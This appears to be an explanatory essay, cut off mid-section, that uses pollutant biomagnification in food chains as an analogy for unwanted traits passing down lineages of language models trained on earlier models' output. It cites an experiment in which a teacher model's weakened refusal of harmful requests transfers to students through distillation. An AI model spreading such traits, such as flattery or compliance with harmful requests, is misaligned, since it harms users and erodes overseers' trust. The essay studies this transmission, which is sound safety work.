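# Biomagnification as a model for traits passed down chains of AI models trained on model output

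## What do polluted food chains and chains of models have in common?

Biomagnification is a rise in a substance's concentration from food to eater, caused by uptake through the diet. Some pollutants rise at several steps in a row, so the animals at the end of a food chain carry far higher concentrations than the water or soil where the chain began. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now form similar chains because developers train many of them on text that earlier models wrote. If an earlier model has an unwanted habit, the ecology of pollutants suggests a way to ask whether the habit will fade, persist or grow in later models.

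### Clear Lake

Hayes et al. (2024), citing a 1960 report by Hunt and Bischoff, trace the first documented case of biomagnification to Clear Lake in northern California. Between 1949 and 1957 the authorities treated the lake three times with DDD, an insecticide closely related to DDT, to get rid of a small gnat. They kept the dose low, using one part of DDD to 70 million parts of water in the first treatment and one part to 50 million, or 0.02 parts per million (ppm), in the second in 1954.

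In the winter after the second treatment, the lake's western grebes, which are fish-eating diving birds, began to die, and people soon reported more than a hundred dead. More died after the third treatment. The bodies showed no sign of infectious disease. Tests eventually found 1,600 ppm of DDD in the birds' fat. Samples from the rest of the lake suggested how it had got there.

| Sample | DDD (ppm) | Multiple of the highest level in the water |
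|---|---|---|
| Lake water, highest dose | 0.02 | 1 |
| Plankton | about 5 | about 250 |
| Plant-eating fish | 40 to 300 | 2,000 to 15,000 |
| Western grebes (fat) | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| One brown bullhead, a carnivorous fish | 2,500 | 125,000 |

These multiples need careful interpretation. The grebe figure is for fat, where DDD collects, and a figure for the whole bird would be lower. *Organochlorine Pesticides in the Environment* (Stickel, 1968), an early government review of the field, reports that healthy herring gulls from Lake Michigan had 99 ppm of DDT and its breakdown products in their breast muscle and 2,441 ppm, about 25 times as much, in their fat. The Clear Lake figures also did not rise consistently with each step, since the highest value in the table is for a fish, not a bird.

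Shortly after the last treatment, chemists could find no DDD in the water. But 23 months later, plankton still contained up to 5.3 ppm, even though many generations of plankton had passed. Fish that hatched months after the spraying stopped also contained DDD.

About 1,000 pairs of grebes nested on the lake before the treatments, and by 1960 about 30 pairs remained. Hayes, McIntosh and colleagues (2022), in *Historical and Recent Breeding of the Western Grebe and Clark's Grebe*, note that other factors, such as mercury poisoning, may have contributed to the deaths and the failed breeding of the 1950s. They also found that the birds have since recovered, averaging 3,123 nests a year in the 2010s.

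### Uptake from water and uptake from food

Ecologists call an organism's position in a food chain its trophic level. Plants and algae are at level 1, the animals that eat them are at level 2, and the animals that eat those are at level 3. Many species feed at more than one level, so their trophic levels often fall between whole numbers.

A high concentration near the top of the food chain does not prove that the chemical came from food, because fish and plankton also absorb chemicals straight from the water. Ecologists use separate terms for the different routes.

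*Bioconcentration* is the uptake of a substance from water until its level in the body exceeds its level in the water. In one experiment that Stickel describes, pinfish lived in water with 0.001 ppm of DDT. Within two weeks, the level in their bodies had settled at 12 ppm, 12,000 times the level in the water, without any contribution from contaminated prey.

*Bioaccumulation* is the build-up from all routes together. The wider term is useful for animals like oysters, which strain their food out of the same water that carries the pesticide, so it is hard to separate what they absorb from food and from water. The amount of build-up also depends heavily on the chemical. Oysters that spent ten days in water with a mixture of eight pesticides concentrated lindane 60 times and heptachlor 17,600 times.

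*Biomagnification* is a narrower term than either. McIntyre and Beauchamp (2006) reserve it for accumulation through the diet that leaves an animal with a higher concentration than its food. Ecologists call the ratio of the animal's concentration to its food's the biomagnification factor (BMF), so a value above 1 means the concentration rose from food to animal. By this definition, the first increase at Clear Lake, from water to plankton, was mostly bioconcentration, and only the later ones can count as biomagnification. Researchers have argued over how much of the load in fish comes from food, but McIntyre and Beauchamp report that most consider food the main route in most situations, especially for chemicals that dissolve poorly in water. Food is more clearly the main route for the grebes, because birds have no gills and take in very little from the water around them.

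In the Green Bay area of Lake Michigan, the concentration of DDT and its breakdown products rose at each step of the food chain. Crustaceans that fish feed on held 0.41 ppm. Alewives, the small fish that researchers recovered from herring gulls, averaged 3.4 ppm, about eight times as much. The gulls' breast muscle held 99 ppm, about 29 times as much as the alewives. The two increases multiply, so the concentration in the gulls was about 240 times that in the crustaceans.

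Whether a chemical climbs like this depends largely on elimination, which covers every process that lowers its concentration in an animal: excretion, breakdown and dilution by growth. Stickel reports that researchers fed bald eagles DDT for two months and then gave them clean food for two more. The DDT and DDD in their tissues fell, but the level of DDE, another breakdown product of DDT, did not measurably fall in that time. A chemical that persists like this builds up from meal to meal and passes to whatever eats the animal. Stickel nonetheless thought the phrase "up the food chain" too simple, because species differ in how fast they absorb, break down, store and excrete the same substance.

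### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It can write answers, essays or computer code by repeatedly picking a likely next word or piece and adding it to the text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each next piece of it. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the piece that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. After trillions of pieces, the model can continue almost any kind of text, good or bad, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

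Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects a much smaller set of requests, each with a good answer, and continues the same kind of training on these examples. This teaches the model to answer questions instead of just continuing their text.

In preference training, people or another model compare several answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This stage can create habits as well as remove them. If the judges tend to favour answers that agree with the user, the model will agree with users more often, even when they are wrong. Many developers add further training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

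Human writing used to supply nearly all the material for these stages. Developers now also use synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. A model can write the example answers for fine-tuning, act as the judge in preference training, or rewrite web pages into cleaner text for pretraining. In distillation, a developer uses such data to train one model to reproduce the behaviour of another, usually to get most of a large model's ability into a smaller and cheaper one. The original method trains the new model to match the older model's probabilities for each next word. A looser form, now very common, uses only text that the older model wrote, so it does not require access to that model's weights.

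### How one model's output reaches another

Deliberate distillation is the most direct route. Someone chooses a model, collects its answers to many requests and trains another model on them. The person who chose the source model knows which one it is, but others may not, and it may belong to a different company.

A developer can also reuse the outputs of its own models, with each version writing, grading or filtering the data for the next. This arrangement is the most likely to form a long chain, because it can become a routine part of building each release. It also gives the developer the best chance of keeping records, since it owns every model involved.

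The remaining route is the open web. People publish model-written text on websites, in forums and in code repositories, and developers later collect it for pretraining along with everything else. Nobody selects a source model, and the text is rarely labeled with the model that wrote it. The collected text comes from many models and many people, in proportions that are hard to establish. Pretraining on it is closer to eating a very mixed diet, whereas distillation from a single model is like living on a single prey species.

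A *trait* is a measurable tendency of a model, such as a stereotype, a verbal tic, flattery or a harmful disposition. Researchers usually measure a trait by asking the model a fixed set of questions and counting how often the tendency appears in its answers. A *teacher* is a model that generates training data, and a *student* is a model that trains on that data. A *lineage* is a chain in which each model trains on data from the one before, so every student except the last is also a teacher.

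### The comparison

In the comparison, a lineage of models corresponds to the food chain, training on a teacher's output to eating, and the strength of a trait to a pollutant's concentration. This implies that change multiplies at each step. A trait that doubles in strength with every generation is sixteen times as strong after four, and one that halves falls to a sixteenth of its original strength. A factor that looks unimportant in a single student can therefore matter a good deal over a lineage. The comparison also implies that traits grow because they are removed slowly. Each round of training adds some of the trait through the teacher's data, while other influences, such as clean data or deliberate correction, remove some of it, and the trait grows only if less is removed than added.

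This is an analogy, not an established theory of AI training. Conservation of mass prevents a grebe from storing more DDD than its surroundings supplied, but no such law limits how strong a student model's tendency to flatter can become. Eating and training are also very different processes, so biomagnification is no evidence that training multiplies a trait. The ecology does offer a quantity to measure, the ratio between one step and the next, and a reason to look for whatever holds that ratio above or below 1. As with the gulls' fat and muscle, a ratio between teacher and student means little unless both have taken the same test.

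A food chain can concentrate one chemical much more than the rest of what is eaten. An animal burns or excretes most of its food, so a chemical that it can neither burn nor excrete makes up a growing share of what is left. A more familiar comparison for models that train on model output is a photocopy of a photocopy, which loses a little detail and gains a little noise with each copy until the page is a blur. That comparison suits what researchers call model collapse, the loss of rare facts and unusual phrasing. But a photocopier degrades the whole page more or less evenly, and it doesn't tend to darken one word with each copy while the rest stays legible.

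If a lineage of models degrades like repeated photocopies, its output should become poorer and less varied with each generation, and a test of general quality would detect the decline. If a single trait builds up as in biomagnification, it could rise steadily while the output remains fluent, accurate and varied, and the same test could miss it altogether. Both could happen in the same lineage, so a test for one cannot rule out the other.

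## Why do some pollutants become more concentrated at each step of a food chain?

How much of a pollutant an animal takes in and loses determines the ratio between the pollutant's concentration in the animal and in its food. Repeating the calculation for each animal in turn gives the concentration at the top of the food chain.

### The balance of one animal

Ecologists write the account as a mass balance. Saunders and Lyon (2026), in *Evaluation of bioaccumulation thresholds for Hyalella azteca and fish*, use a version with two ways in and four ways out. Both authors work for Concawe, the scientific division of the European fuel manufacturers' association, but the equation is a standard one. In slightly simplified form, the concentration in a fish changes each day by

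change per day = (U × W) + (F × a × D) − (g + e + b + r) × C

Here C is the concentration in the fish, W the concentration in the water and D the concentration in its diet. U is the rate at which the fish absorbs the chemical from water. F is the weight of food it eats in a day as a fraction of its own weight, and a is the share of the chemical in that food that the gut absorbs. The letters in the last bracket are daily loss rates: g for loss through the gills, e for excretion in the faeces, b for chemical breakdown in the body and r for growth. Growth is included because it lowers the concentration by spreading the same amount of chemical through a bigger body.

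The losses are proportional to C, so a fish loses more of the chemical each day the more it carries. Its intake does not depend on C at all. A clean fish that starts eating contaminated food therefore gains quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off when daily loss equals daily intake. If food is the only source, the level it reaches is given by

BMF = C ÷ D = (F × a) ÷ k

where k is the total loss rate, the sum of g, e, b and r.

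Suppose a fish eats 2% of its body weight a day and absorbs half of the chemical in its food. If the food contains 1 ppm, the fish gains 0.01 ppm a day. Suppose it also loses 0.2% of its load a day, so it would take about 347 days on clean food to lose half. Its concentration levels off at 5 ppm, where the daily loss (0.2% of 5 ppm) equals the daily gain. The biomagnification factor (BMF) is therefore 5, and three such steps in a row multiply the concentration by 125.

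If the fish instead loses 2% of the chemical a day, a half-life of about 35 days, the concentration in the fish levels off at 0.5 ppm. The BMF is then 0.5, and after three steps the concentration is an eighth of its starting value. A tenfold difference in the loss rate therefore produces a thousandfold difference in concentration at the top of the chain. The break-even point in this example is a loss rate of 1% a day, or a half-life of 69 days, and only chemicals with longer half-lives build up along the chain.

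The formula gives the final concentration, which takes time to reach. Washington State University's *Biotic Phase Transfer* (2003), a set of lecture notes on environmental toxicology, gives the usual rule that an animal reaches about 94% of its final level after four half-lives. For the slow chemical in the example, that is nearly four years, longer than many small fish live. Growth also lowers the BMF. If a young fish eats the same diet but grows by an extra 0.8% a day, its total loss rate rises from 0.002 to 0.01 and its BMF drops from 5 to 1.

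Real chains also differ from the example because animals at different levels eat at different rates. The same lecture notes describe a five-level chain in which every animal absorbs 10% of the pollutant in its food. Animals near the top eat less for their size: 20% of body weight a day at level 3, 10% at level 4 and 5% at level 5.

| Trophic level | Half-life of 10 days | Half-life of 50 days | Half-life of 150 days |
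|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 4.2 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 3.0 | 81.1 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 1.1 | 87.8 |

The concentration of the pollutant with a 50-day half-life rises for two steps and then falls almost to its starting level, although the half-life stays the same. Even the most persistent pollutant's concentration rises by only 8% at the last step. A biomagnification factor (BMF) therefore describes a particular animal on a particular diet, and the value at one step of a chain is a poor guide to the value at the next.

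### How digestion pushes a chemical into the body

The balance gives the final concentration but doesn't explain how a fish can keep absorbing a chemical from food that contains less of it than the fish does. Diffusion normally evens out differences in concentration, so one might expect the chemical to move out of the fish and into the contents of its gut.

The answer depends on how well different materials hold the chemical. Fugacity is a substance's tendency to escape from whatever it is in. At the same low fugacity, a fatty material can hold much more DDT than a watery one. Chemicals diffuse from high fugacity to low, so they can move from a lower concentration to a higher one.

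Suppose a meal contains 10 grams of fat with 10 micrograms of a pollutant dissolved in it. As the animal digests the meal, it absorbs the fat faster than the pollutant. When only 2 grams of fat are left in the gut, they may still hold most of the pollutant, at up to five times the original concentration. The pollutant will then move into the body even if the animal's fat already holds three times as much per gram as the meal did.

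Frank Gobas, an environmental toxicologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, and his colleagues developed this explanation, which ecologists call gastrointestinal magnification. A rival theory held that absorbed fat carries the chemical with it through the gut wall. *Intestinal absorption and biomagnification of organochlorines*, a 1993 paper, found that diffusion mostly controls the uptake, and used data from human infants to show that digestion causes the magnification. Measurements inside the guts of rainbow trout support this. The trout ate food laced with a PCB, one of a family of persistent industrial chemicals. Digestion cut the capacity of the gut contents to hold the PCB fourfold, and the PCB's fugacity in the front of the intestine rose 1.8-fold. The rise was presumably smaller than fourfold because some of the PCB had already passed into the fish.

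Digestion also affects what leaves the animal, because gut contents with little fat left can carry out little of the chemical. *Calibration of the Gastrointestinal Magnification Model* compared how PCBs move into and out of the body across the gut wall in ring doves and koi. In the doves, the ratio of the inward transport rate to the outward one was between 2.9 and 6.3, whereas a gut wall equally open both ways would give a ratio close to 1. Digestion increases the share of the chemical that the animal absorbs and slows its excretion.

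### What makes elimination slow

A chemical that dissolves easily in water leaves a fish through its gills. Chemists predict how easily a chemical will leave this way by shaking it with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for fat, and measuring its concentration in each. The ratio of the concentration in octanol to the concentration in water is written K<sub>OW</sub>. At a ratio of 10,000, the gills clear a chemical fast enough that the fish in Saunders and Lyon's model never accumulate much of it. At a million and above, the gills clear it slowly, and the fish lose it mainly in their faeces, apart from what breaks down.

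Pollutants that dissolve in fat can still fail to build up if the body breaks them down quickly. DDT and the synthetic pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides, both dissolve well in fat, but enzymes break down pyrethroids quickly, so they build up very little. According to figures that Washington State University reproduces, cattle given feed containing 25 ppm of DDT for 28 days had 22 ppm in their fat. Cattle given the same dose of methoxychlor, a close chemical relative of DDT that the body breaks down more readily, had none. Dieldrin, a third insecticide, reached 75 ppm in the fat from the same dose.

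Fish break down some chemicals hundreds of times faster than others. Saunders and Lyon list breakdown rates of 0.002 to 0.031 a day for DDT and other persistent chlorinated compounds, and 0.10 to 0.75 a day for a group of hydrocarbons, sunscreen-type chemicals and one modern pesticide. If breakdown were the only loss in the worked example, the slowest of these chemicals to break down would have a BMF of 5 and the fastest would have a BMF of about 0.013.

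Field data fit this well. In *Trophic magnification of organic chemicals*, Walters, Jardine and colleagues (2016) gathered more than 1,500 measurements of how steeply concentrations of organic chemicals rise through food webs. Concentrations rose most steeply for chemicals with breakdown rates below 0.01 a day and K<sub>OW</sub> values between a million and 100 million. They estimated that a slowly metabolized chemical is almost certain to magnify whatever its affinity for fat, and that chemicals with breakdown rates above 0.2 a day are the least likely to magnify.

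Chemicals can also stay in the body by binding to proteins instead of dissolving in fat. Methylmercury, which bacteria make from other forms of mercury in water and mud, binds to sulfur in proteins. It therefore collects in muscle, and animals are slow to get rid of it. Some PFAS, the family of "forever chemicals" in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, also bind strongly to proteins.

### Lungs and gills

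The balance above applies to fish, which can lose some chemicals through their gills. Birds and mammals have to lose those chemicals in other ways, such as by breathing them out.

In a 2007 paper in *Science*, Kelly and colleagues examined chemicals that animals break down poorly and that have moderate K<sub>OW</sub> values, between 100 and 100,000. These chemicals do not magnify in food webs of fish and other water-breathers, because the gills remove them. But many of them evaporate so little from fatty tissue that air-breathing animals can hardly exhale them, and they can magnify strongly in food webs that include mammals, birds and people. Kelly and colleagues estimated that chemicals of this kind make up a third of the organic chemicals in commercial use. Scientific American's article on the work reported that thousands of chemicals might be able to build up in air-breathers.

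The standard regulatory safety test measures how much of a chemical fish absorb from water. Under European rules, a chemical counts as bioaccumulative if its level in the fish reaches 2,000 times its level in the water. A chemical that leaves fish quickly through their gills will pass, even if it would stay in a seal or a person for a long time.

Birds and mammals also eat more for their size, since they burn food to keep warm. If the animal with the slow loss rate in the worked example ate 10% of its weight a day, its BMF would be 25 instead of 5. Walters and colleagues found the highest magnification in food webs that contain warm-blooded animals. The US Geological Survey, which led the study, suggested that the animals' higher food intake and the longer chains in these webs may both contribute (USGS 2016).

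### Measuring the rise across a food web

Calculating a biomagnification factor (BMF) requires a known consumer and a known food, but most wild animals eat many things. Ecologists therefore often measure an average for the whole food web, called the trophic magnification factor (TMF).

Researchers first give each species a trophic level. If they know its diet, they can average the levels of what it eats and add 1. An animal whose diet is half plants (level 1) and half plant-eaters (level 2) is at level 2.5. More often they use nitrogen, which has a common light form and a rare heavy one. Animals excrete slightly more of the light form, so the heavy form becomes slightly more abundant with each step. The average increase is 3.4 parts per thousand, the figure that *Bioaccumulation and Trophic Transfer of Mercury and Selenium in African Sub-Tropical Fluvial Reservoirs Food Webs* uses.

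The researchers then plot the logarithm of each species' pollutant concentration against its trophic level and fit a straight line. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into repeated addition, so a pollutant that doubles at every level gives a straight line with a slope of about 0.3. The TMF is 10 raised to the power of the slope, which in this case is about 2. A TMF above 1 means the pollutant's concentration rises through the web on average, and one below 1 means it declines.

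Several research groups have pooled such measurements from around the world. Lavoie, Jardine and colleagues (2013), in *Biomagnification of Mercury in Aquatic Food Webs*, covered mercury in 205 food webs. Their slopes are per unit of nitrogen, and the table converts them to factors per trophic level using the 3.4 figure. Prince, Taylor and Angelini (2020), in *A Global, Cross-System Meta-Analysis of Polychlorinated Biphenyl Biomagnification*, estimated factors for PCBs, which come in 209 forms. Ricolfi, Yang and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis reveals PFAS concentrations double with each trophic level*, collected 1,009 TMFs for PFAS.

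| Substance | Average factor per level | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylmercury | about 6.5 | 1.9 to 63 between food webs | Lavoie and colleagues |
| All forms of mercury | about 3.5 | 0.2 to 43 between food webs | Lavoie and colleagues |
| Seven common PCBs, summed | 2.2 in fresh water, 2.4 in the sea | 1.1 to 2.6 between single PCBs | Prince and colleagues |
| PFAS | 2.0 | 1.4 to 3.1 between well-studied compounds with a clear rise | Ricolfi and colleagues |

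A doubling per level is modest next to the figures from Clear Lake, but it produces an eightfold rise over three levels. The increase also varies by compound and food web. Prince and colleagues found that the PCB with the fewest chlorine atoms of the seven rose by only 12% per level in fresh water, while heavier ones, which animals break down more slowly, more than doubled. When they used each study's total for all the PCBs it had measured, the factor fell to between 1.10 and 1.15, probably because the totals include forms that hardly magnify. They also cite individual marine food webs where the factor for summed PCBs ranged from 0.2 to 5.27.

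Part of this spread comes from differences between food webs. Lavoie and colleagues found that mercury magnifies more in cold, unproductive waters, while Walters and colleagues found no link between latitude and the magnification of organic chemicals. But much of the spread comes from how researchers measure, which Ricolfi and colleagues found to be the dominant source of variation for PFAS. Researchers can grind up a whole shrimp, but for a seal or a bear they usually have only some liver, muscle or blood, and PFAS are unevenly spread through the body. TMFs from studies that included single-tissue samples were on average 50% higher than those from studies of whole animals alone. Few of the studies corrected for this.

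A TMF also depends on how researchers assign trophic levels. *Characterizing the presence of polychlorinated biphenyls within Biota Found in New Mexico*, a 2026 study of land animals, reports a factor of 30 per level for PCBs. The researchers assigned all plant-eaters to level 2.0, omnivores to 2.8 and carnivores to 3.8 instead of measuring their levels. The carnivores carried 38 times as much as the omnivores, so concentrations certainly rose steeply, but the exact factor deserves little weight. Borgå, Kidd and colleagues recommend using TMFs mainly to decide whether a chemical magnifies at all, and are more doubtful about using them to predict concentrations in a particular species at a particular site.

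### Substances that decline up the chain

Many substances become less concentrated at each step up a food chain, and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs) are the best-known example. They form when fuel, wood or tobacco burns, and occur in crude oil. Many PAHs dissolve well in fat, so someone forecasting from K<sub>OW</sub> alone would expect them to magnify.

PAHs don't biomagnify in fish, for two reasons. Fish often absorb less than 1% of some PAHs in their food, which Xiao (2015) notes is far less than for other chemicals with a similar affinity for fat. Fish also break hydrocarbons down quickly. With 1% absorbed and a loss rate of 0.1 a day, the fish in the worked example would have a BMF of 0.002, meaning the concentration in its flesh would be one five-hundredth of that in its food.

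Invertebrates are worse than fish at breaking these chemicals down, which helps to explain why the decline begins partway up the chain. In experiments with contaminated water, small shrimp-like crustaceans concentrated pyrene, a common PAH, to 5,970 times the level in the water, while fish concentrated it to only 922 times. A fish that eats such crustaceans takes in a substantial dose but breaks much of it down, so less passes to whatever eats the fish.

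Field evidence supports this. *A critical review and weight of evidence approach for assessing the bioaccumulation of phenanthrene in aquatic environments* compiled laboratory, field and modelled results for another PAH, corrected for how well each animal's body holds it. All but one of the ratios were below 1. The exception, from a mussel, was slightly above 1, which measurement error could explain. Studies cited in *Assessment of Industry-Induced Urban Human Health Risks* also found PAH concentrations falling along marine food chains.

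Metals are less predictable. *Comparison of Pollution Levels, Biomagnification Capacity, and Risk Assessments of Heavy Metals* found that mercury in South China Sea fish rose 2.1-fold per trophic level near the coast and 2.5-fold in the open sea. Lead fell to 0.54 times its level per step near the coast and 0.69 times in the open sea, though the coastal data were too scattered to confirm a decline there. Nickel showed a statistically reliable decline in the open sea, to 0.56 times its level per step, but no reliable trend near the coast. Animals can't break down any of these metals, because they are elements, so the differences must come from how well animals absorb and excrete them.

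### How much of the rise comes from fat?

Predators tend to be fatter than their prey, which raises a serious objection to many claims of biomagnification. In 1995 the toxicologist Gerald LeBlanc argued that much of the apparent food-chain effect has little to do with food. If every animal in a lake absorbs a fat-soluble chemical from the water until its fat can hold no more, the fattest animals, which tend to be at the top of the food chain, will have the highest concentrations. Animals higher up the chain also often eliminate chemicals more slowly, which would raise their concentrations even if they had absorbed all of the chemicals from the water.

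Fattier animals can hold higher concentrations of a pollutant even when none of it comes from food. Pentachlorobenzene is an industrial chemical that fish barely break down. In experiments with water as the only source, its concentration reached 4,229 times the level in the water in the crustaceans that Saunders and Lyon studied, and 6,394 times in fish, after adjustment to a typical fat content of 3% for the crustaceans and 5% for the fish. The difference in fat was enough to explain why the concentration was about one and a half times as high in the fish. An ecologist who found the same two values in a lake might easily mistake them for biomagnification. According to lecture notes from Washington State University, which follow LeBlanc, many supposed cases of biomagnification have turned out to be due to differences in fat, and few chemicals can be shown to magnify through food.

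Researchers can correct for fat by comparing concentrations per gram of fat instead of per gram of animal. The PCB factors in the table use data corrected this way and are still above 2. For PFAS, which have only a partial affinity for fat, Ricolfi and colleagues found that factors were 44% higher on average in studies that did not correct for fat or protein than in studies that did. That is a considerable exaggeration, but it is too small to account for the larger factors in the table.

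Some increases are also too big for differences in fat content to explain. In Lake Michigan, PCB concentrations rose 20- to 30-fold from invertebrates to salmon, two trophic levels up. If the invertebrates were about 3% fat, a salmon would have to be at least 60% fat for fat content alone to account for the increase.

Correcting for fat does not address the other half of the objection, slow elimination, which is better answered by controlling what fish eat. In one experiment, researchers put pumpkinseed sunfish in enclosures on the bed of the Hudson River, which is contaminated with PCBs. Some of the fish could feed on invertebrates from the riverbed, while others were kept in the same river without access to prey. The comparison showed that food was the major source of PCBs. *Biomagnification of polychlorinated biphenyls through a riverine food web* compared PCBs and fat across the animals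 of Pottersburg Creek in Canada and also concluded that food, more than water, determined how much PCB each animal carried.

Slow elimination is a rival explanation to biomagnification, but it is also part of how biomagnification works, because a low elimination rate (k) raises the biomagnification factor (BMF). LeBlanc's objection is about how the chemical enters the animal. It still holds for many chemicals that ecologists have tested only by comparing whole-body concentrations in wild animals, but for PCBs there is strong evidence that they come from food.

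### How long recovery takes

When a source of pollution stops, each animal clears the pollutant from its body at its own rate, but its food remains contaminated until the animals below it in the chain have cleared theirs. Recovery therefore takes longer at each higher level.

Suppose that the food at the base of the chain in the worked example suddenly becomes perfectly clean, and that every animal above it has the slow loss rate of 0.002 a day. The first animal loses half its load in 347 days. The second takes 839 days because it is still eating the first, and the third takes 1,337 days, or more than three and a half years. With the faster loss rate of 0.02, the three would take 35, 84 and 134 days. Slow elimination causes both the high concentration at the top of the chain and its slow decline.

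Real recoveries are usually slower still, because the base of the chain stays contaminated for some time. Sediment can release a chemical for years, and new pollution may still arrive. Each animal also loses the chemical more and more slowly, because a growing share of what remains is in fat or bone that exchanges little with the blood. In 2001 an international treaty, the Stockholm Convention, called for an end to the production of twelve persistent pollutants, including PCBs. Prince and colleagues noted that nearly two decades later, researchers were still finding high concentrations of some of them. In Pottersburg Creek, PCB levels in animals did not change significantly between 1990 and 1993, which the researchers there took as a sign that PCBs were still entering the creek.

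In the Western Scheldt, a polluted estuary in the Netherlands, most kinds of animals had significantly lower PFAS concentrations in 2023 than in 2006 to 2008. A decline like this doesn't always mean there is less pollution, because a bird that switches to prey lower in the food chain will carry less of a pollutant even if the sea is as dirty as before. *Half a Century of Per‐ and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in Northern Gannet Eggs* therefore uses nitrogen in the eggs to correct for changes in the birds' trophic level.

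A ban can also lead manufacturers to replace one magnifying chemical with another. In *PFAS concentrations can double with every step up the food chain* (2025), a University of New South Wales announcement, Lorenzo Ricolfi warns that some newer PFAS sold as safer alternatives may magnify as much as the older ones or more. In his group's data, concentrations of PFOS, which the Stockholm Convention now restricts, rose by a factor of 3.02 with each trophic level, and those of F-53B, an industrial substitute for it, rose by a factor of 3.07.

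## What would the food-chain equation predict for a chain of models?

The biomagnification factor (BMF) compares how much of a substance an animal takes in from food with how much it loses. A similar calculation for one round of training gives the factor by which a trait changes from teacher to student, and repeating it for each round gives a forecast for the whole lineage. This is a simplified illustration, not a tested law of training, and its examples use invented numbers.

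### The step factor

Let x be a trait's strength above the clean baseline, in percentage points. If a clean model flatters the user in 5% of its answers and an affected model does so in 25%, x is 20. The step factor, m, is the product of four numbers:

m = (share of training data from the affected teacher) × (share of the trait's signal that passes the filter) × (transfer ratio) × (share left after corrective training)

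The trait's strength in the student is then

x in the next generation = (m × x) + c

where c is fresh contamination, meaning whatever the student picks up from anywhere other than its teacher.

The transfer ratio is the share of a teacher's departure from normal behaviour that appears in its student. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* by weakening a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They trained one student on the weakened teacher's answers to harmless questions and a control student on the normal teacher's answers to the same questions, then divided the difference between the students by the difference between the teachers. The control accounts for any shift caused by training itself. In one experiment, the normal teacher complied with 4% of harmful requests and the control student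 with 6%.

Suppose half of a student's training data comes from an affected teacher, the filter lets through 80% of the signal, the transfer ratio is 0.5 and corrective training leaves 90% of the trait that transfers. Then m is 0.18. A trait of 20 points in the teacher falls to 3.6 points in the student and to about 0.6 in the student's own student.

The share of a student's training data that comes from its teacher works like the share of contaminated prey in a mixed diet, and in both cases laboratory results need care when applied elsewhere. Fish in laboratory tests usually get enough food to grow fast, which dilutes the chemical more than in many wild fish, so the tests can understate biomagnification. *Growth‐Correcting the Bioconcentration Factor and Biomagnification Factor in Bioaccumulation Assessments* gives the usual correction, which is to subtract the growth rate from the total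 loss rate before calculating the BMF. Experiments on models tend to overstate the effect instead. König and colleagues trained each student only on its teacher's answers, so a developer who mixes such answers with nine times as much clean data should expect a much smaller effect. The equation predicts one tenth of the effect, but this assumes that the effect shrinks in proportion to the teacher's share of the data.

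### Growth, fading and a steady level

Without fresh contamination, a trait grows when m is above 1 and fades when m is below 1. With a steady supply of fresh contamination, a trait can build up even when m is below 1.

| Generation | m = 1.2, c = 0 | m = 0.9, c = 0 | m = 0.9, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 38 | 1.2 | 8.8 |

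In the last column, each student inherits only 90% of its teacher's trait and picks up one new point. The trait levels off at 10 points, where each generation loses one point and gains one. In general, it settles at c ÷ (1 − m), which is very sensitive to m when m is close to 1. With the same one point of fresh contamination, the trait settles at 2 points if m is 0.5 and at 20 points if m is 0.95.

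Taori and Hashimoto (2022) proved a result of the same form in *Data Feedback Loops*. They considered a dataset that grows in rounds, with people labelling some of the new examples and the latest model labelling the rest. If each model is at most a fixed amount more biased than its training data, the total added bias never exceeds that amount multiplied by the ratio of all new examples to human-labelled ones. When the model labels nine in ten new examples, the limit is ten times the fixed amount. This limit is c ÷ (1 − m), where c is the fixed amount and m is the model's share of the new labels.

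Whether adding more fresh data lowers the final level depends on the data. Suppose students copy perfectly, and each trains on a mixture of its teacher's output and fresh data that carries the trait at 5 points. The lineage then settles at 5 points whatever the proportions, because a larger share of fresh data lowers m and raises c together. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) contains a more general proof that a lineage whose fresh data has a fixed bias converges to the biased data and not to the truth. The proportions do affect how fast the lineage settles. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an experiment with image generators over eight generations, in which models that received more fresh data approached their limit faster.

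The formula also implies that lineages should approach the same level whether they start above or below it. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, found a similar pattern when they had a small Google model write instructions and used them as prompts for more, three times over. The share of instructions that leaned strongly male or female rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the least biased set and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% in the most biased set. The gap between them roughly halved, as the formula would predict with an m of about 0.79. But the researchers didn't retrain the model between rounds, so the experiment only resembles a chain of models. A second measure, a count of stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose in two of the three sets and barely changed in the most biased one.

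Treating m as a constant is probably the equation's biggest simplification, and it doesn't always hold for animals either. *Maternal Transfer and Long-Term Population Effects of PCBs in Baltic Grey Seals* describes a computer model in which, if PCBs don't harm the seals, their average BMF is 11 at every level of contamination. Once the model includes harm to fertility and survival, the BMF rises with the contamination of the fish, up to about 35. In language models, König and colleagues found transfer ratios from roughly zero to 0.61, mostly higher when the teacher's trait was stronger. If that holds generally, a weak trait could die out in a lineage where a strong one would last.

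### What corresponds to burning the food?

The step factor is the product of four numbers. Three are shares, so they can't exceed 1, and the fourth, the transfer ratio, exceeds 1 only if a student shows the trait more strongly than its teacher. The step factor therefore can't normally exceed 1, so the equation as it stands doesn't normally predict growth.

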